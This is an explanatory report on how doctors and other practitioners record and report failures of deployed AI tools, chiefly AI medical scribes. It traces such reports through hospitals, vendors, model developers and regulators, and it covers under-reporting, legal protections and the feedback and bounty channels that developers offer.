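# How practitioners' warnings about deployed AI reach developers and regulators

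## Who reports what to whom: the terms and the route

Organisations use AI systems to draft medical notes, check essays, search case law, transcribe interviews and steer vehicles. The people who work with these systems often see them fail before the developers do, because the failures happen during their work. Whether anything changes depends a good deal on whom they tell and what they can show. Most of the evidence comes from health care, which has long experience with similar warnings about medicines and medical devices.

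In an invented case, a doctor uses an AI scribe, a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the doctor to check and sign. The patient has no known allergies and says so. The program leaves out the word "no", so the draft reads "known allergies". The doctor spots the mistake, puts the word back and signs.

The doctor is the *practitioner*, a person who works in a field where an AI system is in use and can judge its output by that field's standards. The hospital that put the scribe into use is the *deployer*. A *developer* is an organisation that builds an AI model or product. This scribe has two developers: the vendor that built and sells it, and the company that built the language model it runs on. A *flaw* is any condition or behaviour of an AI system that can lead to unsafe, insecure or otherwise undesirable effects, whether or not harm has occurred. If the scribe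 tends to leave out negatives, that tendency is a flaw.

Because the doctor caught the mistake in time, the event was a *near miss*. If the doctor had signed the note without noticing, a colleague might have read it, withheld penicillin and chosen a weaker antibiotic that failed. That would have been an *incident*, an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. The colleague might then have filed an *adverse event report*, which says that harm followed the use of a product but doesn't require proof that the product caused it. The FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, deliberately sets a low bar, telling people who fill in its voluntary form that "suspicion of an association is sufficient reason to report".

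Real scribes make similar mistakes. In *英國NHS警告：AI醫療記錄系統出錯，誤記藥物與診斷恐危及病人安全* (2026), the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報 (Sing Tao Daily) described a British case in which a scribe changed "no demyelination" (no loss of the sheath around the nerves) to serious nerve damage, which alarmed the patient. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. Errors about allergies and medication were the largest group, at 111 of 618 verified findings.

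Sources define these terms differently. The definition of a flaw used here follows *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) uses "incident" only for events that led to harm and "hazard" for those where harm was plausible. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts near misses as incidents, so the mistake the doctor caught would be an incident under its definition but not under the OECD's. The meaning of "deployer" also varies. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), it means the company that integrates a model into a service, which in the example would be the scribe's vendor.

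### The supply chain behind one note

It is not obvious whom the doctor should tell. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar product as an example. One organisation trains a language model, an app company adapts it, and two hospitals supply the data for the adaptation, so at least four organisations contribute to a single summary of a doctor's visit. A separate company may supply the speech recognition.

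The "no" could have been lost at several points. The speech recogniser may have misheard it. The language model may have dropped it while condensing the transcript, perhaps because the vendor had instructed it to be brief. Or the software may have incorrectly filled in the "Known allergies" heading in the hospital's own template. These errors all look the same to the doctor, but a different organisation would have to fix each one.

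The organisations themselves may not be able to tell either. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of the standing instructions (system prompts) that companies give to language models, points out that every organisation in the chain can add its own, often without the others' knowledge. An organisation that sees bad output then cannot work out whether its own prompt, someone else's, or the combination caused it. This is part of a wider problem that researchers call the "accountability horizon", which *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) explains as companies seeing little of the chain beyond the partners they have contracts with. A hospital, for example, knows its vendor but may know nothing about the vendor's suppliers. The vendor can blame the model, and the model's developer can blame the way the vendor built it into the product. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes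 this stand-off, and adds that an update to the base model can bring new errors into a product without the deployer's knowledge.

One scribe vendor, Canvas Medical, has published an account of how it handled such complaints. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) followed 107 comments from clinicians who used the company's scribe, Hyperscribe. Eight of the comments were about statements credited to the wrong speaker. In one case, a patient talked about her father's psychiatric problems and the note recorded them as hers. The team traced the fault to vague wording in a prompt, rewrote it, and switched to a speech-to-text supplier with better speaker recognition. Complaints of this type fell, but it is hard to say which of the two changes caused the drop.

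On the company's benchmark, the baseline version and three versions with reworked prompts and structure all had median scores of about 84%. The version that brought in newer language models had a median of about 95%. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models improved quality more than changes to prompts or structure alone. If so, much of the power to improve the notes lay with companies the clinicians had no dealings with.

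In practice, a doctor's warning will often have to pass from the hospital to the vendor and then to the model developer, and it can stop at any of the contracts between them.

### From noticing to feedback

A warning that leads to a repair goes through eight stages. The practitioner first has to *notice* the mistake, which is hard because an AI scribe's mistakes read fluently. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* raises the possibility that they are more uniform than clinicians' own mistakes and stand out less on the page, so that routine review misses them. The practitioner then has to *attribute* the mistake to the AI. A missing "no" could also come from a mumbled answer or from the doctor misspeaking, and a doctor who settles on one of those explanations will have nothing to report about the software.

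*Recording* means keeping the evidence: the faulty draft, what the patient really said, the time, and the product and its version. Correcting the note may erase the faulty draft, and the version may be impossible to get. When Fox and colleagues audited three scribes, they could not obtain a version identifier for any of them and had to label the notes by date. *Reporting* means the practitioner sends the record to someone else.

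After that, the work falls to whoever receives the report. *Triage* is the first sorting of reports by validity, severity and who should handle them. *Investigation* means looking for the cause, as Canvas Medical did with its mixed-up speakers. *Action* might be a new prompt, a different supplier, a caution to users, withdrawal of the product or a decision to do nothing. *Feedback* means telling the reporter what came of the report. A doctor who never hears back may well not report again.

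Five kinds of recipient are open to a practitioner:

- The employer, usually also the deployer, can switch the tool off, change how staff use it or press the vendor.
- The developer can change the product.
- A regulator can compare reports from many sites and has legal powers over some products; in the United States, according to the FDA's *Reporting By Health Professionals*, clinicians report voluntarily, while hospitals must report deaths they suspect a medical device of causing.
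- A professional body or safety organisation can warn a whole profession and advise on safe use.
- A public database can put the account where other users and researchers will find it.

The available reporting channels depend on the product. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reported that 27 scribes were in use and that none was regulated as a medical device, so an English doctor with a faulty scribe might reasonably be unsure which regulator to tell.

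The recipients also differ in what they know and what they can do. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) compares three of them. The company that runs the system knows the most, including when it was updated, and can fix the fault directly, but it can also define the problem narrowly or ignore it. A hospital does not own the scribe, but as a customer it has some influence over how the vendor develops it. An outside body knows almost nothing beyond what the reports contain and cannot change the product, but it can put pressure on the company through the press or the courts.

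### What practitioners see and what they cannot

Developers commonly test a scribe on a fixed set of consultations. For Canvas Medical's test, twenty clinicians wrote scoring criteria for 823 cases, but they still found some things very hard to turn into criteria. They had the most consistent trouble with treatment plans, such as medication changes, follow-up appointments and orders for scans. These are among the parts of a note that most directly affect a patient's care.

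Some errors are obvious only to someone who was there. Two of the three scribes that Fox and colleagues audited added physical examinations to the notes of telephone consultations. The findings read well, and only someone who knows the consultation was by telephone can tell that no examination took place. Other errors take local knowledge to spot. One scribe wrote *pantoprazole*, a drug for stomach acid, as *plantenzorg*, which is Dutch for plant care, and the heart drug *nebivolol* became a remark that the patient "reports no fun". *Transforming Cardiology with AI* also mentions a draft from the cardiologists' clinic that advised continuing chemotherapy.

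Practitioners can also judge what an error would do. In one chest-pain consultation from the audit by Fox and colleagues, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. A doctor knows that patients with a suspected heart attack need aspirin quickly and that this entry could keep them from getting it, whereas a tester without medical training might score it as one wrong entry among many. Practitioners outside medicine have the same advantage. A teacher who watched a pupil write an essay knows that a detector is wrong if it labels the essay AI-written, whatever the detector's average accuracy.

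But the doctor sees only one clinic, and cannot tell from it whether the scribe is dropping negatives at other hospitals, whether the vendor changed the model last week, or how many notes came out right. Without that last figure, complaints cannot establish the base rate, the share of all uses in which the failure occurs. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, examined 50,123 consultations by 470 physicians in a large US hospital system. Physicians left written comments on 467 of the consultations, under 1%. Only 55 physicians commented, and one of them wrote 151 comments. A cluster of complaints about sleep medicine seems to have come from a single specialist, so it is evidence that the scribe made mistakes in that clinic, but not that it is worse at sleep medicine than at anything else. Medication mistakes made up 18.5% of the safety-related comments,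 but this doesn't show what share of notes contained them. A lack of complaints doesn't show that the notes were right either, since physicians may correct an error without reporting it.

Even an audit of every note leaves the failure rate uncertain. Fox and colleagues found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of 565 notes under a strict standard of review. In a sample of the same notes, the figure ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the standard they applied. A doctor who says that the scribe "does this all the time" may be right but cannot show it. A single warning can establish that a failure happens, but establishing how often it happens requires many reports and a count of uses. Pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines after they go on sale, has faced this problem for decades.

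### Security researchers and company insiders

Two other groups report problems with AI systems, and channels designed for them can suit practitioners badly. One group, security researchers, deliberately tries to make a system misbehave, often by acting as an attacker, and aims to give the developer steps that reproduce the fault. Some developers pay for these findings through bug bounties. Dai, Raji and colleagues observe that bug bounties typically aim to resolve each report individually and do not look for patterns across reports.

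The doctor whose note was missing a "no" was not attacking the system and probably has no steps for reproducing the error. The consultation happened once, the recording is confidential if it still exists, and the same audio might produce a correct note on a second run. The doctor can report that the note was wrong and judge what it could have led to. A team that expects a reproducible exploit may consider this a weak report. It becomes stronger evidence when forty other doctors report the same error, provided someone is counting the reports.

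An employee who discloses something about their own AI company may know about internal test results, or about a risk that managers saw and accepted, which no practitioner could learn from using the product. The disclosure concerns the company's conduct as much as the system's behaviour. The employee may break a confidentiality agreement and lose their job, so whistleblowing law matters more to them than the design of a reporting form. Wei and Heim exclude both whistleblowing and security incidents from their study of incident reporting. A doctor who goes to a newspaper after their hospital ignores repeated warnings about an AI scribe is also disclosing something about an employer, and faces some of the same risks.

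## Recording a failure at work, and why most are never reported

A doctor who finds that an AI scribe has dropped the "no" from an allergy record needs to correct the note quickly, because a colleague may rely on it within the hour. The correction may erase the faulty draft, so the doctor should save a copy first.

### What to save

An investigator will want seven things:

- **The input.** For a scribe, this is what the patient said, as close to word for word as the doctor can manage, plus the recording if the product keeps one. Vendors may delete audio on a schedule, so a request to keep it should go in the same day.
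- **The output.** The exact wording matters, and a screenshot also captures the heading and template around it.
- **The expected output.** A doctor may find this too obvious to write down, but an engineer at the vendor may not see what is wrong with "known allergies".
- **The time.** It lets the vendor find the right entry in its logs. It also stands in for the version number when the product doesn't show one, as with all three scribes in the audit by Fox and colleagues.
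- **The product and version.**
- **The settings,** such as the template, the language and any custom instructions.
- **The consequence,** both what happened and what could have happened.

*From model failure to system harm* proposes a longer list for health care. It adds the product's intended use, what the user did with the output, any group of patients the fault affects, whether it has happened before and, where possible, how many times staff used the product over the same period.

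Vague reports are of little use even to people who want to learn from them. Schwappach, Hautz and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, asked Swiss physicians to describe recent safety incidents involving electronic medical records. The team could not classify 24 of the 409 events because the descriptions were too vague. One read only "medication administration error", which does not show whether the software was involved.

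The same list works outside medicine. A teacher who thinks an AI detector has wrongly flagged an essay would keep the essay, the score, the date and the detector's name. The teacher could check the score against the pupil's earlier drafts or the document's edit history, as the doctor checks the AI's output against the patient's spoken answer.

Next, the practitioner removes personal data. Even without a name, a rare diagnosis, a clinic and a date can together identify a patient. The practitioner can replace a date of birth with an age band, and should mask the header of any screenshot. If the employer's incident system has a protected field for the patient's record number, the practitioner should enter it there so that authorised colleagues can find the original, and leave it out of the free text and any copy that leaves the organisation. Nobody should paste a real consultation into a public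 chatbot to see whether it makes the same mistake.

The last step before filing is to check whether the failure recurs. The doctor can look through other recent drafts, or read an invented consultation aloud to the scribe several times. Finding no further errors proves little, because these systems can give different outputs for the same input. If a scribe drops the "no" in one of every 30 consultations, ten test runs will all come out right about 71% of the time. The doctor would need about 90 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. A busy clinician should spend at most a few minutes on this and file the report whatever the result.

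### A completed report

The doctor's report might look like this. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Summary | The AI scribe changed "no known allergies" to "known allergies" in a draft note. |
| Date and time | 14 October 2026. The draft appeared at 10:42. |
| Product and version | The hospital's AI scribe. The screen shows no version number. I have asked IT for it. |
| Use and setting | Drafting a note for a doctor to check. Adult outpatient clinic, face to face, no interpreter. |
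| Settings | English, "new patient" template, summary length "brief". |
| Input | I asked about allergies. The patient said, "No, no known allergies." This is from memory, but the answer was clear. The vendor keeps audio for 30 days. Please ask it to hold this file. |
| Output | Under "Allergies": "Known allergies." The draft named no substance. |
| Expected output | "No known allergies." |
| What I did | Took a screenshot, corrected the line and signed the note at 10:50. |
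| Consequence | Near miss. The patient came to no harm. |
| Possible harm | A colleague could have withheld penicillin and chosen a weaker antibiotic. |
| Recurrence | I checked 30 other stored drafts for patients who had told me they had no allergies. One had lost the "no". Ten test runs with an invented patient came out right. |
| Not known | Whether the speech recognition, the summary or the template caused the error. Whether other clinics have it. |
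| Request | Please warn other users to check the allergy line, send this to the vendor, and tell me the outcome by 28 October. |
| Attached | Screenshot with the patient's name and number masked. |

The report separates what the doctor saw from what the doctor inferred, and contains no guess about the cause. The recurrence line gives the number of failures and the number of notes checked. It excludes the draft that prompted the search, since including it would inflate the rate. One failure in 30 is still a very rough figure, consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one in 1,200 to about one in six. But the hospital can conclude from it that the first error was probably not isolated and that someone should search a larger set of notes.

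### Who should receive it

The report should first go into the employer's incident system. This dates it, brings it to people who may lawfully open the patient's record, and provides something to cite if the failure happens again. Telling a colleague does none of this, but it was the most common response among the Swiss physicians who had seen a recent incident. 41.0% told colleagues and 34.7% told a supervisor, while only 32.2% used a critical incident reporting system and 25.6% told the IT department or the vendor.

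A copy should go to whoever is responsible for the tool. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), a white paper from Duke University's health policy institute and Duke Health, recommends naming two people for each tool: a "business owner" who knows the work it supports, and a "technology owner" who knows the tool itself. A hospital that buys an AI scribe from a vendor still needs a technology owner on its own staff, and some hospitals appoint someone from IT. A practitioner can ask who these people are. If nobody knows, that is a second problem worth adding to the report.

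It makes sense to report a failure outside the organization when it involves serious harm or when the law requires notifying someone. It also makes sense when the fault probably affects other sites, because one hospital can protect its own patients but has no way to warn the others. The same applies when the employer has no working reporting channel, or has received the report and done nothing while the failures continue. Except in an emergency, it is usually better to file internally first, even if an outside report follows the same day. The internal reference number is evidence that the employer knew, and in some countries having filed internally also affects the reporter's legal protection.

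### What well-prepared employers do

Hospital staff already report medication errors and equipment faults through internal systems. Duke Health, a group of hospitals and clinics in North Carolina, has built AI reporting into its existing system. According to Joyce and colleagues, the person filing an ordinary safety report can flag that AI was involved. An AI clinical reviewer, a monitor from the AI governance team and the people responsible for the tool then join the usual review. The reviewer records the severity, the root cause and the potential for harm, even if someone prevented it. The tool's owners carry out the fix, and severe events go to the governance leadership.

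Complaints that don't amount to safety events, such as a confusing screen or a poor fit with a clinic's workflow, go into a separate central repository. Duke also keeps dashboards of issues by tool, location and severity, with counts adjusted for volume so that a tool doesn't look more dangerous just because it is used more often.

The design is sensible, but there is no evidence yet of how well it works. Joyce and colleagues don't report how many failures the flag has revealed, and one of them, Nicoleta Economou, directs the Duke programme. Economou said at an event in March 2026, covered in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), that Duke was still introducing the flag. Raj Ratwani, who directs a safety research centre at MedStar Health, another US hospital group, said at the same event that MedStar's reporting system has a similar option,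 which he called "a weak solution". Staff often don't connect a problem with the AI behind it, so they have no reason to use the option.

The white paper lists other measures that hospitals could copy:

- a searchable inventory of every clinical AI tool in use, with the person accountable for each;
- a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button for outputs that look wrong or strange;
- training on known risks and on how to report, before staff start using a tool;
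- contracts that require vendors to announce version changes that could affect safety;
- a plan for switching the tool off, with a substitute way of working.

In 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, which develops guidance on responsible AI in medicine, issued joint guidance that covers what counts as reportable. According to Joyce and colleagues, it treats unsafe recommendations, declining performance and near misses as patient safety events. The doctor's allergy error qualifies under that definition, although nobody was hurt.

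Few employers seem to have all of this in place. Joyce and colleagues found no widely adopted procedures for keeping patients safe when hospitals use clinical AI. Bryan Health, one of their examples, has five specialist groups that each ask 12 questions about a proposed tool before it goes into use, but is still working out how to oversee tools afterwards.

The gap was larger at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a national health service for military veterans. In January 2026 its inspector general's office reported that the health service had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI (VA OIG, 2026). The leaders who introduced AI chat tools for clinical use had not coordinated with the department's patient safety centre.

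In June, VA OIG published a fuller report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). It describes an internal application where staff shared 135 prompts, 79 of them clinical. Leaders had compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed each user's responsibility. VA OIG also found no AI-specific way to report safety events arising from AI-written documentation, and recommended building AI risks into the existing patient safety programmes. Clinicians could still file ordinary safety reports, but the department had no reliable way to identify those that involved AI.

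### How many failures go unreported

No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked practitioners whether they reported an AI error and to whom. The closest figures come from the Swiss study of electronic medical records. Of the 1,933 physicians who completed the survey, 398 said that in the previous four weeks they had seen an incident involving the record system that put patient safety at risk. About half of them (49.7%) made no formal report, and 17.6% told nobody.

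These figures may be skewed, because fewer than one in ten of the more than 20,000 physicians who were sent the survey completed it, and those with a bad experience may have been more likely to answer. The physicians also decided for themselves what counted as an incident. A crashed record system is easier to notice than a fluent AI-generated sentence with one word missing, so the share of AI errors that go unreported could well be higher.

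Research on AI scribes also suggests, indirectly, that most failures go unreported. In a study by Dai, Huang and colleagues, physicians commented on under 1% of consultations, while Fox and colleagues found failures in nearly a third of notes. The studies differ in setting and in how they define an error, so the gap does not measure under-reporting. Still, physicians are probably not commenting on most of the errors.

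British evidence is broader but less precise. The MHRA, the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices, ran a public call for evidence from December 2025 to February 2026 for its National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. The results, published in June (MHRA, 2026), draw on 761 responses, about two thirds of them from individuals. Health professionals said that staff under-report safety incidents in general and named workload as a major reason. Some respondents didn't know that the Yellow Card scheme, the MHRA's channel for reports about medicines, also covers medical devices, including those that use AI.

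The respondents chose to take part, and the MHRA gives no counts for either point, so the exercise shows that some professionals hold these views or lack this knowledge, but not how many. One health professional asked for a central reporting system "that mirrors the MHRA Yellow Card system" and covers hallucinations and misdiagnoses. Much of that already exists for AI diagnostic devices, but there is a gap for AI scribes. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* quotes recent MHRA guidance that some products intended only to transcribe or summarise consultations are not regulated as medical devices.

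Evidence on why people don't report failures is even weaker. Researchers have tested how often doctors miss errors in AI drafts and counted how often software design contributes to medication errors. Evidence that workload, blame, contracts and unanswered reports keep people from reporting comes mostly from what staff and managers say.

### When nobody connects the failure with the AI

Some users don't know that AI is involved, because it may arrive in an update to software they have used for years or rank a list of patients in the background. Joyce and colleagues name inconsistent awareness among staff as a cause of under-reporting, though they base this on discussions with health systems and other experts rather than on measurement. A label on the screen would help. The inventory would also help, because an incident reviewer could look up which AI tools a ward uses even if the reporter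 didn't know about them.

In other cases the user knows about the AI but the fault looks like a human mistake. Schwappach and colleagues argue that when a badly designed screen leads to a medication error, staff will probably report it as a medication problem, because that is what they can see. They cite a study of 9,000 safety reports about medication and electronic records in children's care, which found that usability problems had contributed to a third of the incidents. The study measured this only for conventional software. An AI scribe makes attribution harder because the doctor signs the note, so a colleague who reads a mistaken "known allergies" the following week sees it as the doctor's error.

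Doctors may also miss an AI system's error, in which case they can't report it. Ratwani described simulations in which physicians used AI drafts to answer patients' messages, and 75% failed to catch an error in the draft. The rate in real clinics may be higher or lower.

For that reason MedStar plans to test its AI tools at regular intervals, using a test similar to an existing one for hospitals' clinical decision support software. Such tests can find faults that look like human error without anyone having to report them. They will miss some errors that practitioners are good at spotting, such as a record of a physical examination that never took place, so a hospital needs both tests and reports.

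When a tool gets worse gradually, there may be no single event to report. If an AI scribe's notes get slightly worse after each update, the doctor might edit a little more each month and eventually stop using the scribe. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* makes this point with a hypothetical triage tool. Doctors who find it unhelpful ignore it, and neither they nor the manufacturer has any incentive to file a report. The example is plausible, but nobody has measured how often this happens.

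A practitioner can report a trend even if no single error seems worth reporting. For example, "In September I corrected about one allergy entry a week, and since the update on 2 October it has been about one a day" is a useful report. Employers can also set thresholds in advance for errors and declining performance, as Joyce and colleagues recommend, and start a review when those thresholds are reached. For an AI scribe, they could usefully track how much of each draft doctors rewrite.

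### Workload, blame and unanswered reports

Filling in a full incident form can take longer than correcting the mistake. *AI-Based Patient Safety Incident Reporting System for Nurses (SAFE-Nurse)* lists workload, limited feedback and a culture of blame as common reasons why nurses don't report, and the British call for evidence also supports workload as a reason. Both sources concern safety incidents in general. A workable remedy is for the software to fill in the details it already has, such as the time, version, template and draft text, so that the doctor only has to say what was wrong. SAFE-Nurse uses AI to help nurses write reports, but its developers have so far published only an assessment of its content and apparent suitability, so whether it leads to more reports is unknown.

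Making reports easier to file creates more work for the people who process them. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software*, a study of health professionals' views, found that these people are often unit managers with many other duties. Some compiled statistics by hand or printed reports out to complete them, because the software was slow or lacked functions. If a hospital adds a one-click button for reporting AI errors but gives no one time to read the reports, it will only move the delay to a later stage.

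People who report an AI error may fear being blamed for missing it. A doctor who reports that the scribe got an allergy wrong last month, for example, may also be admitting to having signed the note without catching the mistake. The law offers little reassurance. In the British call for evidence, 50% of health professionals said that existing law on liability for healthcare AI was insufficient, and another 36% said it had gaps. The respondents chose to take part, so their views may not be representative, and the figures don't show that uncertainty about the law stops anyone from reporting.

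Contracts can add to the worry. Ratwani said that vendors of electronic health records typically insert a "hold-harmless" clause, which leaves the hospital responsible if the software contributes to harm. He sees the same pattern emerging with AI. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reported in November that the American Medical Association wants developers and health organisations to be held responsible for their own parts. The association argues that physicians should not have to protect patients from harm by AI when so much of a tool's development and deployment is outside their control.

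Several bodies have proposed or begun remedies. Joyce and colleagues suggest legal "safe harbors" to protect organisations that share safety information. Britain's National Commission recommended that contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers spell out each side's responsibilities, partly so that front-line staff don't carry them all. The government accepted all 44 recommendations in October 2026, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). NHS Resolution, which runs indemnity schemes for the health service in England, has published guidance on how they apply to AI. More simply, an employer can immediately promise in writing that staff who report a missed AI error will not be disciplined for the miss alone.

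People also stop reporting when they hear nothing back. SAFE-Nurse lists limited feedback among the causes of under-reporting, and the National AI Commission discussed giving professionals better feedback on the incidents they report. Neither gives a figure for how many people stopped reporting after a report went unanswered. Hospitals could remedy this with little effort by acknowledging each report, naming the person dealing with it, giving a date for the next update and sending a note of the outcome, even if they decided to do nothing.

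A reply to a warning doesn't guarantee action, as Australia's Robodebt scheme shows. The scheme used a fixed automated rule, not AI. It averaged a person's annual income across the year to check whether they had been overpaid benefits, which produced false debts for people whose earnings varied. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who handled such cases and later gave evidence to the Royal Commission into the scheme, wrote to the head of the department in February 2017 to explain what was going wrong. The government didn't stop relying on income averaging alone until November 2019. Taylor knew the work, had specific examples and reached the person in charge. The better reporting forms and faster acknowledgements that hospitals are now considering would not have changed the result, because the department's leaders were committed to the scheme. A practitioner in that position needs a way to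 report outside the employer, and legal protection for using it.

### Confidentiality clauses and retaliation

Some contracts between vendors and hospitals restrict what staff may disclose about the software. Schwappach and colleagues say these "gag clauses" stop clinicians from sharing material such as screenshots of safety problems, and call them an important barrier to open reporting. They cite earlier work on electronic records but don't say how many contracts contain them. It is unclear how common the clauses are in contracts for AI scribes.

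Practitioners rarely see these contracts, so they may hold back a report because of a restriction that doesn't exist. They can start by asking the employer's legal or purchasing team in writing whether the contract limits reports to regulators, safety organisations or other users. It will seldom restrict an internal incident report, since the hospital is a party to the contract. If the contract restricts screenshots, a description in the practitioner's own words may be safer, though that depends on the wording. Employers have more power before they sign, when they can insist on an exception for safety reports.

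In the United States, a 2020 federal rule under the 21st Century Cures Act bars developers of certified health record software from restricting users' communications about matters such as usability and security. It gives special protection to hazard reports made to government agencies and safety organisations. The rule would not cover a stand-alone AI scribe without that certification.

Protection against retaliation also varies by country. In Great Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers in any sector who disclose information if they reasonably believe that it shows a danger to someone's health or safety and that disclosing it is in the public interest. The test is easiest to meet when the worker reports to the employer. To report to an official regulator, the worker must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true. The conditions for going to a newspaper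 are much stricter, though having already told the employer can help to meet them. The Act also cancels any term in an agreement between worker and employer that would prevent a protected disclosure. It doesn't cancel terms in the hospital's contract with the vendor, but those generally bind the hospital, not the individual doctor.

In the United States, legal protection for staff who report problems varies by profession and state. The federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 prohibits healthcare providers from punishing staff who report in good faith to a patient safety organisation, an independent body that collects and analyses such reports. It also covers staff who report to their employer intending the information to be passed on to such an organisation. California also protects health workers who complain to their own hospital, an accrediting body or a government agency.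 Neither law would cover a teacher who complained about an essay detector. The teacher would have to rely on employment law, a union agreement or state whistleblowing rules. In the European Union, the AI Act extends the general whistleblowing directive to people who report breaches of the Act, but an AI scribe can make serious mistakes without anyone having breached it.

No figures seem to exist on how often employers retaliate against practitioners who report AI failures. A doctor who files one allergy error through the normal system probably runs little risk. The risk is greater for someone who keeps objecting after managers have decided to keep the tool, or who reports the problem outside the organisation. That person should keep dated copies of their reports and any replies, with patient data removed, and speak to a union, professional defence organisation or lawyer before contacting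 the press.

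## Reporting a failure to the AI developer

Once the allergy report is in the hospital's incident system, someone has to send it to a company that can change the scribe. That is usually the vendor, which has a contract with the hospital and takes its support tickets. The hospital's technology owner should file the ticket, because the vendor will want to discuss settings and logs with someone who has access to them.

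The hospital should attach the doctor's record to the ticket and ask the vendor to say in writing whether it can reproduce the error, whether the cause lies in its own software or a supplier's, whether it has passed the report to that supplier, and whether other customers have seen the same error. Because each ticket has a date and a number, the hospital can track how long the vendor takes to reply and how many tickets lead to a change.

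Vendors' public reporting policies are less help. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI vendors' vulnerability disclosure policies, which set out how outsiders can report security weaknesses. They found no reporting channel at 96 vendors (36%), and only 48 mentioned problems specific to AI. Their examples of companies that have no channel or refuse reports about AI include Otter, a transcription service that many journalists use. The study didn't cover ordinary customer support, where a journalist whose transcripts keep misquoting people can still complain.

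About half of the companies that build models addressed AI problems in their policies, compared with 17% of other vendors. Piao and colleagues suggest this may be because the other vendors don't control the models they use. They recommend that these vendors forward reports to the model's developer or name the AI services they depend on. Until more vendors do so, a doctor who doesn't know which model the scribe runs on can reach the model's developer only through the vendor.

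Many practitioners also use ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Copilot directly. Suppose the doctor uses a chatbot to summarise referral letters, and it sometimes leaves out the same "no". In this case the doctor can complain to the company that runs the chatbot, but most of the company's reporting channels are for other kinds of problem.

| Channel | What it is for | The doctor's repeated error |
|---|---|---|
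| Customer or enterprise support | Faults in a product the customer uses | Fits |
| Feedback button | Poor answers | Fits, but the developer also receives the conversation |
| Content report form | Illegal content and breaches of the developer's rules | Usually out of scope |
| Security disclosure programme | Security weaknesses, without payment | Out of scope |
| Bug bounty | Security weaknesses, for payment | Out of scope, though some developers offer another route |
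| Safety bounty | Listed kinds of misuse, for payment | Out of scope, with a possible exception at OpenAI |
| Invited expert testing | Whatever the developer asks the experts to examine | Open only to those invited |

### Feedback buttons and report forms

Users can press a thumbs-down button in a second, and some developers ask them to report wrong answers this way. In *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, Google invites feedback on any response that is inaccurate or that the user feels is unsafe. In *How can I report incorrect or inaccurate answers?*, Gomez asks users of the AI search engine Perplexity to send a link to the query, a description of the error and the result they expected.

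The button can also send confidential information. A doctor who presses it under a summary of a real referral letter may be sending a patient's details to the developer. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the entire conversation for up to five years. It may also use the conversation to train its models, even for business customers, whose chats it excludes from training by default. Google also attaches the conversation to the feedback. Its trained staff review feedback, and the company keeps what they have reviewed for up to three years.

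On Anthropic's team and enterprise plans, an account owner can switch off the feedback button. A hospital has good reason to do that unless its contract with the developer covers patient data. The doctor could instead try to trigger the error with an invented letter and give feedback on that, though triggering it may take many attempts.

Google doesn't let people with school accounts, or with certain work accounts, add comments or attachments when they rate a Gemini response. A teacher using a school account can therefore mark an answer as bad but can't explain what is wrong with it. Google also has a "Report a problem" form that takes text and a screenshot, and its help page lists no such restriction for that form.

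Content report forms are a poor fit for the doctor's error, because a summary that gets an allergy wrong probably breaks neither a law nor a usage policy. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users to press thumbs-down and choose "Safety or Legal concern" if a conversation may break its terms or the law. The form in OpenAI's *Report Content* has the same purpose, and the company asks anyone reporting illegal content to name the law if possible. The form has an advantage over a button because OpenAI tells people who submit it to expect confirmation that their report has arrived.

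### What the bounties pay for

About 40% of the vendors that Piao and colleagues studied ran a bug bounty, and another 16% had a disclosure programme that took reports without paying for them. The policies mentioned hallucination (a model stating something false or invented) seven times, and six of those mentions excluded it.

The four largest Western developers all exclude wrong answers from their main bounties, but they redirect such reports differently. Anthropic's rules, dated May 2026, exclude hallucinations, harmful content and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). The company asks people to email model safety concerns with enough detail for staff to replicate them. It also lists an email address where users can report safety issues. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, an outside record of the company's terms, says this address also accepts reports of inaccurate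 outputs. It is probably the best route for a doctor using Claude, who can leave the patient's details out of an email and include an explanation.

In October 2025, Google opened a separate reward programme for reports of AI flaws, which pays up to $30,000. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, direct people with concerns about content to the feedback button instead. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists hallucinations among the problems the programme doesn't cover.

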